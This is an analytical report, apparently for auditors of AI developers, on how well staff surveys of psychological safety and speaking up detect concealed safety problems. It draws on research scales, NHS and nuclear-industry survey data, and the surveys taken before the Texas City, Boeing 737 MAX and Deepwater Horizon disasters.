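Psychological safety correlates strongly with learning and information sharing, as Edmondson's theory predicts. Voice is the outcome closest to raising a concern, but its correlation is only half that of learning behaviour. Squaring .31 gives about .10, so differences in psychological safety account for roughly a tenth of the differences in voice. Voice in these studies also means suggesting improvements to how people work, which is usually less risky than accusing a director of hiding a test result. Frazier and colleagues had too few studies to estimate the correlation with voice at group level.

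Even these figures are probably too high. Only 13 per cent of the correlations in the meta-analysis came from different sources, such as an employee's rating of psychological safety and a supervisor's rating of performance. Correlations were 27 per cent higher when the same people supplied both measures at the same time than when the measures came from different sources at different times. Psychological safety had a correlation of .40 with subjective ratings of individuals' task performance and .07 with objective measures.

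People's reports of psychological safety can diverge from records of how they interact. *Psychological Safety Framework in Pull-based Open Source Projects* (Sesari, Sarro and Rastogi, 2025) surveyed 57 contributors to open-source software, who submit code changes for others to review. It asked how safe they felt and how often they experienced nine kinds of interaction during code review, and all nine were positively associated with feeling safe. But an index of such interactions, built from the records of 60,685 proposed code changes in 26 projects, had no significant association with how safe people said they felt. The survey was small, and the index may have been a poor one. Still, an auditor should not expect a safety score to match a pattern in the company's software records, or treat a mismatch as proof that either is wrong.

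Open disagreement may also lower the score. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into three-person online teams for ten-minute discussions, without telling them that some teammates were AI systems. Participants reported less psychological safety when the AI teammates were contrarian. Strangers in a short chat are very different from long-time colleagues, but the result suggests that a team with a persistent internal critic could score lower than a team where nobody objects, even though an auditor might prefer the team with the critic.

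### The scale as an audit instrument

The biggest limitation for an auditor is that all seven items concern the team, and none mentions a manager, an executive or the board. An employee can be comfortable with close colleagues and still believe that objecting to a release would end their career.

Edmondson found, for example, that one of the company's product development teams did not question the goal management had set. An interviewee said that members "were worried about getting their hands slapped". Edmondson treated this as a lack of psychological safety in the team, but the punishment they feared would have come from management. Members of such a team could truthfully give high scores on all seven items if they trusted each other.

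A good score can therefore come from a safe team inside a company that punishes dissent. The members may even have grown close because they share a low opinion of their leaders and complain about them to each other. A low team score can also make a company look worse at hearing concerns than it is. For example, an engineer with unpleasant teammates might trust the head of safety and report problems there.

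The items also cover the wrong subjects for an audit. Admitting a mistake or asking for help mostly risks the speaker's own reputation, whereas objecting to a release threatens the plans, bonuses and deadlines of other people, who may have the power to retaliate. The item about raising "problems and tough issues" would cover such an objection, but it would also cover minor complaints, such as one about the meeting schedule.

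The scale could still help an auditor find where teammates discuss errors openly, which matters because many safety problems begin as a small mistake that only one or two people know about. The auditor could also use very low scores to decide where to hold interviews. But a high score would not be evidence that employees know the channels, feel able to use them, use them or escape punishment when they do.

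### Instruments closer to the purpose

Some scales include separate items about the team leader. O'Donovan and colleagues developed a 19-item composite scale in 2020, with nine items about the leader, seven about colleagues and three about the team as a whole. *The Survey Measure of Psychological Safety and Its Association with Mental Health* tested a Japanese version on 400 workers. The answers formed two factors, one for the leader and one for colleagues and the team together, which suggests that people distinguish between safety with their leader and safety with their colleagues.

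A total score hides the difference between how staff rate their colleagues and team and how they rate their leader. Suppose staff give an average of 6 out of 7 to the ten items about colleagues and the team, but only 3 to the nine about the leader. The total is 4.6, which looks mediocre but not alarming. *Effectiveness of a Group-Based Psychological Safety Intervention to Prevent Workplace Bullying*, a trial that used 19 items divided in this way, calculated subscale scores as well as a total. An auditor should ask for both.

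In *The development and validation of the Chinese safety climate scale*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured attitudes to physical safety at work with separate subscales for the organisation and the work group, which they tested on 1,570 employees of Shanghai Disney Resort. The questions would need rewriting for an AI developer, but separate subscales would let an auditor see whether staff trust their group and distrust the company.

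Healthcare researchers have produced scales specifically about speaking up, including two that William Martinez and colleagues published in 2015 after surveying junior doctors in American hospitals. One measures the climate for raising concerns about patient safety, and the other measures the climate for raising concerns about unprofessional behaviour. Separating them is useful because people may find it easier to point out a wrong dose than to report a rude or dishonest senior colleague. Similarly, employees of an AI developer may find it easier to say that a test was inadequate than to say that someone misreported it. The scales also cover whether speaking up leads to change, which Edmondson's items leave out.

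David Schwappach and Aline Richard's questionnaire, developed for Swiss hospitals, also measures behaviour. It includes items on psychological safety, encouragement and resignation (the feeling that speaking up is pointless), as well as how often staff recently had concerns, voiced them and withheld them. An analyst can therefore separate people who stayed silent from people who had nothing to report. However, all the answers are self-reported, so people who are afraid may not admit that they held back.

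Voice scales focus on the act of speaking up. Some distinguish promotive voice (suggesting improvements) from prohibitive voice (warning about harmful practices or events). Auditors will usually care more about prohibitive voice.

Silence scales usually separate the reasons for holding back, such as fear, resignation or a wish to protect a colleague. The reason matters because an anonymous channel might help frightened staff but would do nothing for those who think management ignores every report. Sesari and colleagues cite a study of software professionals in which psychological safety was more closely associated with less silence than with more speaking up. If that holds at AI developers, a survey that measures only speaking up would miss much of the effect of psychological safety.

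| Instrument | What it covers | Main gap for an audit of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Edmondson's seven items | Mistakes, help and respect among teammates | Nobody above the team |
| O'Donovan's composite scale | Safety with the leader, colleagues and team | Executives and the board |
| Martinez's two climate scales | Speaking up about patient safety and about unprofessional behaviour | Written for clinical areas |
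| Schwappach and Richard's questionnaire | Climate, recent concerns, speaking up and holding back | Written for hospitals |
| Voice scales | How often someone makes suggestions or gives warnings | Whether they had anything to report |
| Silence scales | Withheld concerns and the reasons | Relies on frightened people to admit it |

### Items for an AI developer

None of these instruments fits an AI developer without changes. A short set could borrow from several of them and cover one level of the company at a time:

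| Item | Level | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| "People on my team can say that a safety test was inadequate." | Team | Edmondson's item on raising problems |
| "I could tell my teammates that I made a mistake in a safety test." | Team | Edmondson's item on mistakes, made positive |
| "I could tell my manager that our own work is unsafe without harming my position here." | Manager | Scales with leader items |
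| "I could tell executives that they should delay a release without harming my position here." | Executives | New |
| "I could take a concern that executives had dismissed to the board without harming my position here." | Board | New |
| "The company investigates safety concerns even when this could delay a release." | Company | Speaking-up climate scales |
| "In the past 12 months, did you keep a serious safety concern to yourself?" If yes: "Why?" | Own behaviour | Silence scales |

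The first six items could have five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", plus "don't know". Many junior staff will have no idea how the board would react, and an auditor would learn something from a large number of "don't know" answers. The auditor should report each level separately, because in an average, high scores for friendly teammates could offset low scores for a frightening executive.

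All six are positive statements, to avoid the confusion that negative wording caused in the translated scales, but people who agree with everything will get a high score. Asking "How safe would it be to...?", with answers from "very unsafe" to "very safe", might reduce this problem, and a pilot could compare the two formats.

These items are only a draft, and nobody should set a pass mark on them yet. Even Edmondson's scale has no established cut-off scores, according to *Burnout and Psychological Safety*, a study of medical students. Researchers who need a cut-off choose their own. For example, *Relationships between changing communication networks and changing perceptions of psychological safety* counted how many of the seven items a person rated at least 6. Someone with an adjusted answer of 5 on every item would score 0 out of 7 by that method, but 5 out of 7 by the usual average.

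Published averages do not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues pooled scores from scales with between four and ten answer points. Their average for military samples was 7.39, which is above the maximum of Edmondson's seven-point scale.

Before anyone could defend a pass mark, the new items would need several tests. *How can we measure psychological safety in mental healthcare staff?*, which describes a new questionnaire for British hospital staff, lists factor analysis, both kinds of reliability and comparison with existing questionnaires as work to complete before its questionnaire is final. For an AI developer, the work might run as follows:

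- Interview 15 to 20 staff about what they think each item means. "Unsafe" could suggest a model that helps to make weapons to one person and a model that insults users to another.
- Pilot the items with several hundred people, and check whether the answers separate by level as intended.
- Repeat the survey after two or three weeks, ideally with no reorganisation or controversial release in between.
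- Test invariance across languages, offices and jobs, including contractors if they take part.
- Check whether scores predict behaviour that someone has measured independently of the survey.

The last test is the most important for a pass mark and much the hardest. Suppose an investigation of 100 teams finds that 20 had concealed a serious problem. With a pass mark of 5 out of 7, 14 of those 20 teams fail, but so do 24 of the other 80. So 6 teams that concealed a problem pass, and most of the teams that fail had concealed nothing. Moving the mark would reduce one error and increase the other, so choosing it sensibly requires data of this kind and a judgment about how bad each error is.

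A pass mark for a whole company would be even harder to set, because there are so few companies to compare. The Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine. In a sample that small, a correlation between survey scores and some measure of concealed problems would have to be about .67 or higher to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, more than double the .31 that Frazier and colleagues found for voice. To produce enough data within a few years, developers would have to pool team-level results collected using the same survey items and the same definition of a concealed problem.

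## What have healthcare and nuclear surveys found, and do scores track safety?

Enough hospitals and nuclear power plants have surveyed staff about raising concerns for researchers to compare the scores with safety records. These comparisons test criterion validity, which is how closely scores track an outcome measured independently of the survey. Organisations with better scores tend to have better safety records, but most of the associations are modest, and none of the studies shows that willingness to speak up caused the better records.

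### The NHS Staff Survey in England

The largest working example is the annual staff survey of England's National Health Service (NHS), which began in 2003. According to the NHS Staff Survey's national briefing (2026), the organisers invited more than 1.5 million people in autumn 2025, and 766,285 replied, a little under half. All 206 NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services, must take part. The published national results cover the 751,088 replies from their staff.

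Four of the questions are about raising concerns. In two of them, staff rate their agreement with "I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice" and with a statement that they are confident the organisation would address the concern. The other two cover the same points for anything that concerns them, clinical or not. The organisers also combine the four answers into a sub-score from 0 to 10.

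| Percentage of staff who agree | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure raising a clinical concern | 75.2 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Confident the organisation would address it | 59.5 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 55.5 |
| Safe to speak up about anything | 62.1 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| Confident the organisation would address it | 49.8 | 48.7 | 50.1 | 49.5 | 47.6 |
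| Raising-concerns sub-score (0 to 10) | 6.54 | 6.44 | 6.46 | 6.45 | 6.37 |

All five figures were at five-year lows in 2025. The charity Patient Safety Learning saw no significant change in recent years, which is also a fair description, because most of the fall on the two clinical questions happened between 2021 and 2022 and the changes since have been small. With about 750,000 replies, even a small change is unlikely to be due to chance. In a company survey with 400 replies, however, six people changing their answers would produce a fall of 1.5 points, the size of the latest fall in the share who feel safe to speak up about anything.

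For clinical concerns, the gap between the share of staff who feel secure raising them and the share who are confident the organisation would address them stayed between 14 and 16 percentage points throughout the five years. At least 15 per cent of staff must therefore feel secure raising a clinical concern without being confident that the organisation would address it. A developer that asked only whether staff felt safe would not identify this group.

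The published percentages count only people who agree or strongly agree, so the 29 per cent who did not say they would feel secure include people with no firm opinion as well as people who are frightened.

In the 2025 survey, 86 per cent of staff said their organisation encourages people to report errors, near misses and incidents, but only 59 per cent said it treats those involved fairly. *Openness in the NHS* describes an older version of the survey that also asked whether the organisation blames or punishes people involved in errors. That question is missing from the 2025 briefing, although it addresses an auditor's concern about retaliation more directly than the remaining questions do.

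Staff's self-reported behaviour has not always moved in the same direction as their confidence. Among those who had experienced harassment, bullying or abuse, the share who said that they or a colleague had reported it rose from 48.9 per cent in 2021 to 54.9 per cent in 2025, a five-year high. In the same year, confidence in raising concerns reached a five-year low. These trends are compatible, because reporting an abusive patient is very different from reporting a dangerous surgeon. But an auditor who expected climate scores and reports to rise and fall together could be misled.

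### Differences between trusts and occupations

Scores vary widely between types of trust. In 2025, the share of staff who felt safe to speak up about anything was 69.8 per cent at community trusts, 65.5 per cent at specialist hospital trusts, 64.7 per cent at mental health and learning disability trusts, 59.0 per cent at general hospital trusts and 54.5 per cent at ambulance trusts. The 15-point gap between community and ambulance trusts is far larger than any change in the national average since 2021.

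Ambulance trusts were also the only type to finish above their 2021 level of 51.4 per cent. *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025), from the National Guardian's Office, had already noted slight gains there after a review of the whole ambulance sector. The office supported the NHS's speak-up guardians, who help colleagues to raise concerns. An ambulance trust scoring 58 per cent would look poor beside the national average but good beside its peers. A developer's security and research teams may differ in the same way, so an auditor should be careful about comparing them.

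The briefing does not split these four questions by occupation. An earlier analysis by the National Guardian's Office (2024) found that doctors' confidence in raising clinical concerns fell from 75.1 per cent in 2021 to 69.4 per cent in 2023, with declines among both trainees and consultants. Doctors' confidence started level with that of other staff and fell about two points further. Occupations differ much more on a related question about whether staff can make improvements happen in their area of work. In 2025, 57.3 per cent of registered nurses and midwives said they could, compared with 22.7 per cent of operational ambulance staff.

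### How regulators and boards use the scores

The NHS Staff Survey began as a developmental tool, and according to its technical guide, its main purpose is still to help organisations improve staff experience. The National Guardian's Office once built an index from four of the survey's questions for similar reasons. According to NHS Providers' *On the Day Briefing*, trusts could use the index to compare themselves with others, and struggling trusts could "buddy up" with higher scorers.

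The results now have consequences as well. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, uses them to monitor whether trusts meet essential standards. A minister cited the latest fall as a reason for further action, in a foreword to the final annual report of the National Guardian's Office. And under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27*, the raising-concerns sub-score counts towards every trust's rating:

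1. NHS England gives the trust a score from 1 to 4 on each metric that applies to it.
2. It averages these scores and uses the result to place the trust in one of four segments, where 1 is the best.
3. It publishes the segments and ranks similar trusts in league tables, which it expects boards to use to drive improvement.
4. It considers the segment alongside a rating of the trust's leadership when deciding how closely to supervise it. The worst-placed trusts can face enforcement action and restrictions on senior managers' pay.

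The score for raising concerns has little effect on a hospital trust's average. If the average covers 30 metrics, moving from the worst score to the best on this one changes it by only 0.1. Managers may still feel some pressure to improve the score, because NHS England also publishes results for individual metrics.

The survey score counts towards the rating, but the percentage of safety incidents that cause harm does not. NHS England calls the harm figure "contextual", a label it usually uses when data are too weak, too hard to compare or partly outside a trust's control. The manual for the previous year's framework, *NHS Oversight Framework 2025/26*, required each metric to clearly indicate good performance. The survey score can meet that requirement only if trusts that score well are safer or better at hearing concerns.

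### Two American questionnaires

Many hospitals elsewhere use one of two questionnaires about patient safety. One is the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, which the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released in 2004 and revised in 2019. It covers subjects including staffing, handovers, openness of communication and the response to errors. Respondents also say how many safety events they have reported in the past 12 months and rate their unit's overall safety.

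The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire grew out of a survey of airline crews. Its six parts cover teamwork, safety climate, job satisfaction, management, working conditions and whether staff recognise how stress affects their performance. One item is about whether staff find it difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care.

An overall safety rating is a poor test of whether culture scores track safety. For example, *Patient safety culture among European cancer nurses* compared 12 dimensions of safety culture with an overall safety grade. The association between open communication and the grade differed significantly across four countries. Even a strong, consistent association would prove little, because the same nurses supplied both ratings.

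### Staff scores and hospital deaths

Researchers in England can use a more independent outcome, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator. It divides the number of patients who died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge by the number expected from national averages, given the patients' ages, illnesses and other characteristics. A value of 1 means as many patients died as expected. Most trusts are fairly close to 1. In data for 2010 to 2015, *The impact of management practices on relative patient mortality* found a value of 0.88 at the 10th percentile and 1.12 at the 90th.

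Toffolutti and Stuckler (2019), in *A culture of openness is associated with lower mortality rates*, compared this indicator with a staff openness score for 137 hospital trusts. After they adjusted for hospitals' operating capacity, each extra point of openness was associated with 6.48 per cent lower mortality. The evidence does not establish their conclusion that greater openness had improved care, because the scores and the deaths both come from 2012 to 2014, which makes it hard to know which influenced the other.

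The size of the association is also a reason for caution. *When Doctors and Nurses Can Disclose and Discuss Errors*, a university news release by Todesco, reports that the average openness score rose from 13.63 in 2012 to 16.49 in 2014. If each point reduced deaths by 6.48 per cent, that rise would have cut hospital mortality by about 17 per cent in two years, which would be extraordinary. The mortality indicator could not confirm such a fall, because it compares each trust with the average for England.

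The openness score also measured more than whether staff felt free to speak. It correlated at .84 with the share of staff who said their hospital trust took action after an error, and the component most closely linked to mortality was good procedures for reporting errors. A well-organised hospital could score well on both even if some of its nurses were afraid of their consultants.

Borrelli, Birch and Spencer (2023) found a much smaller association in *How does staff and patient feedback on hospital quality relate to mortality*, using quarterly data from 128 hospital trusts between April 2016 and March 2019. They measured the share of staff who would recommend the organisation's care to friends and family, not willingness to speak up. A trust where this share was 10 percentage points higher had a mortality ratio only about 0.003 lower, roughly 1 per cent of the difference between the 10th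 and 90th percentiles. The statistical model explained about 4 per cent of the variation in mortality. The study compared recommendations and deaths over the same period and had no data on the size of each trust or similar characteristics.

Reported harm is harder to interpret than deaths. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* found slightly more incident reports at English trusts whose staff said the organisation encouraged reporting (a correlation of .26) or gave feedback on changes (.20). Trusts that penalised staff for incidents tended to have fewer reports. Neither the number of reports nor the amount of harm in them was significantly associated with mortality. More reports could mean that more is going wrong or that staff are more willing to report it, so treating every report as a failure would make more open trusts look less safe.

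### Staff scores and nuclear plant performance

The nuclear industry offers a closer comparison for an auditor because it has surveyed staff about raising concerns and keeps detailed performance records. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) analysed answers from 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those operating. The survey ran from June to August 2010 and went to about 100 randomly selected people at each site, of whom an average of 46 replied.

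The final version had 60 items covering nine aspects of safety culture. One aspect, willingness to raise concerns, had six items, including one about whether respondents were afraid to tell their supervisor about their own mistakes. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average scores with 11 performance measures for 2010, the year of the survey, and again for 2011. The table shows seven of the measures. A negative correlation means sites with better scores had fewer problems. Bold figures are statistically significant.

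| Performance measure | Whole survey, 2010 | Whole survey, 2011 | Willingness to raise concerns, 2010 | Willingness to raise concerns, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | **−.37** | **−.27** | **−.29** | **−.31** |
| Staff complaints to the regulator | −.21 | **−.36** | −.16 | **−.38** |
| Inspection findings that suggest wider weaknesses | **−.39** | −.20 | −.21 | −.10 |
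| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −.23 | **−.30** | **−.31** | −.24 |
| Impurities in plant systems | **−.27** | **−.45** | −.22 | **−.36** |
| Events due to human error | **−.36** | −.22 | **−.37** | −.16 |
| Accidents that injured workers | .01 | −.25 | −.04 | −.21 |

Willingness to raise concerns correlated significantly with performance in six of 22 comparisons, which covered 11 measures in both years. If the two were unrelated, about one correlation would be significant by chance. The measures overlap, so the comparisons are not independent, but the pattern is probably not just luck.

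A correlation of about −.3 is still a weak basis for judging any one organisation. If scores and performance both followed a bell curve, about 60 per cent of sites with above-average scores would also have above-average performance, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Staff complaints to the regulator had the strongest correlation with willingness to raise concerns. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people may complain to the regulator when they have lost confidence in the plant's own process. But a site could also have few complaints because its staff are too frightened to contact anyone.

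Survey scores could not be tested against the outcome closest to an auditor's question, which was whether inspectors had recorded a serious issue with a site's "safety conscious work environment". *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* describes this as an environment that encourages employees to take concerns to management or the regulator without fear of retaliation. None of the 63 sites had such an issue at the end of either year, so there were no differences between sites for the scores to correlate with. Staff may have felt free to speak at every site, but inspectors may also have struggled to find the people who did not.

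Some kinds of survey item correlated with outcomes more strongly than others. Scores for "questioning attitude", which included whether personnel promptly identify and report conditions that affect safety, correlated at −.41 with complaints to the regulator in 2010 and −.48 in 2011. Scores for personal responsibility averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little connection with most outcomes. Nearly everyone agrees that raising safety concerns is their responsibility, so an auditor learns little by asking about it and would probably learn more by asking what colleagues do when they notice a problem.

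When Morrow and colleagues put all nine aspects into one statistical model, willingness to raise concerns had no significant association of its own with any outcome. This doesn't show that it is unimportant, because it correlated at .81 with management's commitment to safety, and 63 sites are too few to separate aspects of culture that usually go together.

### Why the correlations may mislead

Something else may improve both the scores and the outcomes. Borrelli and colleagues note that earlier research had linked nurse staffing to both staff satisfaction and mortality. A well-staffed hospital might have happier nurses and fewer deaths even if nobody there ever challenged a doctor. In that case, a low score would still help an auditor find risky organisations, but a high score would give the auditor much less reason to conclude that staff would report a danger.

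Staff also know a good deal about how their organisation is performing. Engineers at a plant that inspectors have just criticised may rate it poorly on everything, including its openness to concerns. *The friends and family test* notes that it is difficult to establish the direction of causality in studies of staff views and clinical outcomes.

Running the survey before measuring outcomes helps, but it does not rule out a common cause for both. Morrow and colleagues compared 2010 nuclear survey scores with 2011 outcomes but did not adjust for each site's 2010 performance. A site that had been badly run for a decade could have had low scores in 2010 and poor results in 2011 for that reason alone. A better test would be whether scores predict the next year's performance among sites with similar records in the survey year.

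Some evidence suggests that staff are not only reacting to past events. Morrow and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Clarke, which found a correlation of .22 between safety climate and accidents in 25 retrospective studies and .35 in six prospective ones. If scores mainly reflected past accidents, the retrospective studies should show the stronger correlation. But they also cite a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which safety climate did not predict the following year's accident rate. Most of this research concerns injuries to workers, which may have little to do with whether anyone would report a flawed reactor or a flawed AI model.

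All these estimates are imprecise because they come from small numbers of organisations. Even with 63 sites, a correlation of −.31 is compatible with a true value from about −.07 to −.52. Morrow and colleagues also describe a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, in which the correlations between safety climate and accidents were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. With 13 installations, a correlation would have to be about .55 to reach significance, larger than any in the table above.

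### What transfers to AI developers

A developer could use the NHS questions with little rewriting. It could ask whether staff feel secure raising a concern about an unsafe model and, separately, whether they are confident that the company would address it. It could then ask the same two questions about concerns of any kind. NHS staff were 11 percentage points more likely to feel secure raising clinical concerns than to feel safe speaking up about anything that concerns them, so a survey that asks only about technical safety may overstate how safe staff feel speaking up in general.

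These correlations cannot be assumed to hold for AI developers. Morrow and colleagues say it is unknown whether they would hold in other industries, and that no established threshold separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one. There are too few AI developers to repeat the study across companies. They also have no agreed measure of safety performance, whereas American nuclear sites all count unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation.

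Nuclear operators do, however, offer a model for creating such a measure. Major accidents are too rare to analyse, so the industry tracks smaller events that happen more often. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, owns the survey data and shared them with the regulator under a formal agreement. If AI developers pooled their teams' survey scores, they could similarly agree on which events to count and give the figures to an independent body. Three candidates are:

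- **Missed tests:** how often a release goes ahead without a safety test that the company's own rules require. This is fairly objective, but a company could improve its record by requiring fewer tests.
- **Overdue fixes:** how many known safety problems remain open after their deadline. Teams that look harder for problems would find more of them and might look worse as a result.
- **Outside complaints:** how many staff take a safety concern to a regulator or another outside body. This had the strongest link with willingness to raise concerns in the nuclear study, but there might be only one or two cases a year at an AI developer, and managers could reduce the number by frightening people.

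## Have surveys given warning before serious failures?

Yes, many staff surveyed at BP's Texas City refinery, at Boeing and on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig described pressure, fear or neglected hazards before a disaster happened. A survey can pick up a serious problem while there is still time to act. But these cases can't show how often a bad result precedes a disaster, because bad results that weren't followed by one rarely become public.

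### Texas City: managers accepted the findings

An explosion at the Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes a staff survey conducted shortly before. The plant manager, Don Parus, commissioned the survey after a fatal accident in September 2004, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*. He wanted the "brutal facts" about the site. The Telos Group, a safety culture consultancy, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors.

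In January 2005 the consultants reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" at the refinery. They had never seen such intense worry among the people "closest to the valve". Staff described dangerous conditions that persisted after leaders were told about them, because "the unit cannot come down now". Workers ranked making money as management's highest priority and people as its lowest.

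The findings most relevant to an auditor were about blame. Many employees felt blamed when they got hurt, or thought investigators were too quick to settle on operator error. Yet the refinery had adopted a "Just Culture" policy in 2004, under which it would punish deliberate rule-breaking but not honest mistakes. An auditor who read only the policy would have thought much better of the refinery than one who read the Telos report.

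The refinery's records also suggest that people kept quiet. The explosion involved a blowdown system, which was meant to deal safely with material released from the unit. Of eight earlier incidents involving that system, three appeared in no BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. A business plan dated 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, listed the risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" and warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

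The site's leadership team accepted the report's findings and in February presented the main ones to two senior BP refining executives. The company had asked for a 25 per cent budget cut for 2005, and the plant manager had got less than half of that cut reversed. At the February meeting, the site's managers asked for another $41 million in the 2006 budget.

BP's executives considered intervening further but decided against it because injury rates had improved. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the plant manager summarised the survey for his supervisors and told them that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

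Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, so they are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The executives acted on a reassuring injury rate despite an alarming survey. An auditor who finds a bad survey result should ask what other figures management relies on, and whether those figures measure the same danger. At an AI developer, executives might be reassured by a low rate of user complaints, which would be little evidence of whether engineers had skipped a safety test.

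### Boeing: the chief executive cited a better number

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In November 2016, while the aircraft was going through certification, Boeing had surveyed its authorised representatives, the employees who do certification work on behalf of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their position is a little like that of a safety evaluator at an AI developer, who judges a model that their own employer wants to release.

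More than 520 people answered the survey, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). About 200 of them, or 39 per cent, believed they had experienced undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. Twenty-nine per cent of respondents were worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure, according to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee.

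Other answers looked much better. More than 80 per cent were confident that there were procedures for dealing with undue pressure, and 97 per cent knew how to report it. When a member of Congress asked about the 39 per cent at a hearing in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised the 97 per cent.

His figure was about whether staff knew the channel, but the question was whether they had come under pressure. Boeing's survey was better designed than many because it treated knowledge of the channel, pressure and fear of reporting separately.

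Boeing summarised the results in a presentation on "key learnings and next steps", apparently for its authorised representatives and project administrators across all commercial aircraft programmes. Its chief engineer told Congress that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat these representatives, and that the FAA had audited and agreed with its actions. But the FAA was still looking into possible undue pressure years later, and sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). After the crashes, Boeing created a new organisation to review safety concerns and allegations of undue pressure, according to its written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives.

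A whistleblower gave Congress Boeing's internal employee survey, which the company had not included when it formally provided documents, according to BloombergQuint's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*. An auditor who asks a company for its staff surveys should therefore also ask some of the staff which surveys they remember answering.

Boeing's leaders were also slow to act on a warning from someone who gave his name. In June and July 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, raised concerns about the pace of production and recommended halting the line. After he retired, he wrote to the chief executive and, in February 2019, to every board member. He says no board member replied. Boeing did not slow production until April 2019, after the second crash. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either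 crash. Still, his experience suggests that a better survey would not have been enough at Boeing, because leaders also have to be willing to act on what they hear.

### Deepwater Horizon: a reassuring summary

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Its owner, Transocean, had commissioned a study of its safety culture from the inspection company Lloyd's Register in November 2009, according to a statement quoted by Energy Voice. Two inspectors were on the rig from 12 to 16 March 2010. They ran focus groups and interviewed at least 40 Transocean workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman, which cites the *New York Times*.

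The newspaper obtained the report and published parts of it that July. According to a passage in Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010), "almost everyone felt they could raise safety concerns" and expected action if the problem was "within the immediate control of the rig". But many workers feared reprisals if they reported mistakes or other problems, according to a passage quoted in Harper's *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (2010). Some thought equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance.

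These findings are compatible. A worker might willingly report a loose handrail that the crew could fix that afternoon, but hide their own mistake. The same worker might see no point in complaining about a maintenance schedule that people onshore controlled. The condition about "the immediate control of the rig" is therefore the most important part of the favourable finding.

Transocean's summary of the report described safety management on the rig as "relatively strong" and said that workers viewed the managers on board very positively. A director who read only the summary would have had little reason to worry. The explosion also came five weeks after the inspectors left, so Transocean would have had little time to act even if its managers had taken the harshest comments seriously.

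The survey's coverage is another limitation. Transocean employed 79 of the 126 people on the rig on the day of the explosion. If the inspectors spoke only to Transocean's workers, they missed workers from the companies that employed the rest, more than a third of those on board. An AI developer that surveys its own employees but not its contractors would have a similar gap.

Deepwater Horizon is only a partial example of a survey that missed the problem, because the inspectors heard about fear and poor maintenance, even though the summary played them down. Cases where staff gave good scores on everything before a disaster are harder to document. Investigators have little reason to dwell on a survey that found nothing wrong, and the company may not want to draw attention to how wrong the survey was.

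Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's rail administration in which the questionnaire results differed from the interviews. Rolfsen concludes that questionnaires alone are not enough.

The disaster cases support this, because much of the useful detail came from what people said or wrote in their own words. At Texas City, an average score could have shown that staff were worried, but not that leaders had refused to shut down a unit. Boeing's respondents gave managers specific problems to fix when they wrote about heavy workloads, schedule pressure and the confusion of holding two roles.

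### Averages that cover too many people

A company-wide survey gave BP an earlier hint of trouble in June 2004, nine months before the explosion. It found that "mistakes may be held against people", which is almost the same complaint as the first item on Edmondson's scale. But the result covered all of BP's business units, so it gave executives no particular reason to worry about Texas City. The Telos survey was far more useful because it covered only the refinery.

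The Boeing survey has a similar weakness. BloombergQuint reports that it covered staff working on a range of airliners, so the 39 per cent figure is not specific to the 737 MAX. If 100 of the 520 respondents worked on the MAX, and 70 of them felt undue pressure along with 133 of the other 420, the overall figure would still be 39 per cent, but the rate would be 70 per cent on the MAX and 32 per cent elsewhere. The overall figure is also consistent with pressure being the same everywhere, or lower on the MAX.

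A single hospital survey figure can cover thousands of people who do very different work. At Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital Trust in England, almost 300 babies died or suffered harm because of poor care, according to an inquiry's final report. *Less than half of staff at maternity scandal trust feel able to speak out*, in The Independent, reported that in the trust's 2021 staff survey, 49 per cent of staff felt safe speaking up and 34 per cent thought the trust would address their concerns. The national figures that year were 62 and 50 per cent.

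The trust's scores were clearly poor, but they were not an early warning, because the scandal was already public and may have lowered them. They also combined maternity staff's answers with those of everyone else at the trust, so fear among maternity staff could have gone unnoticed if most other staff were content.

### The poor scores that nobody investigates

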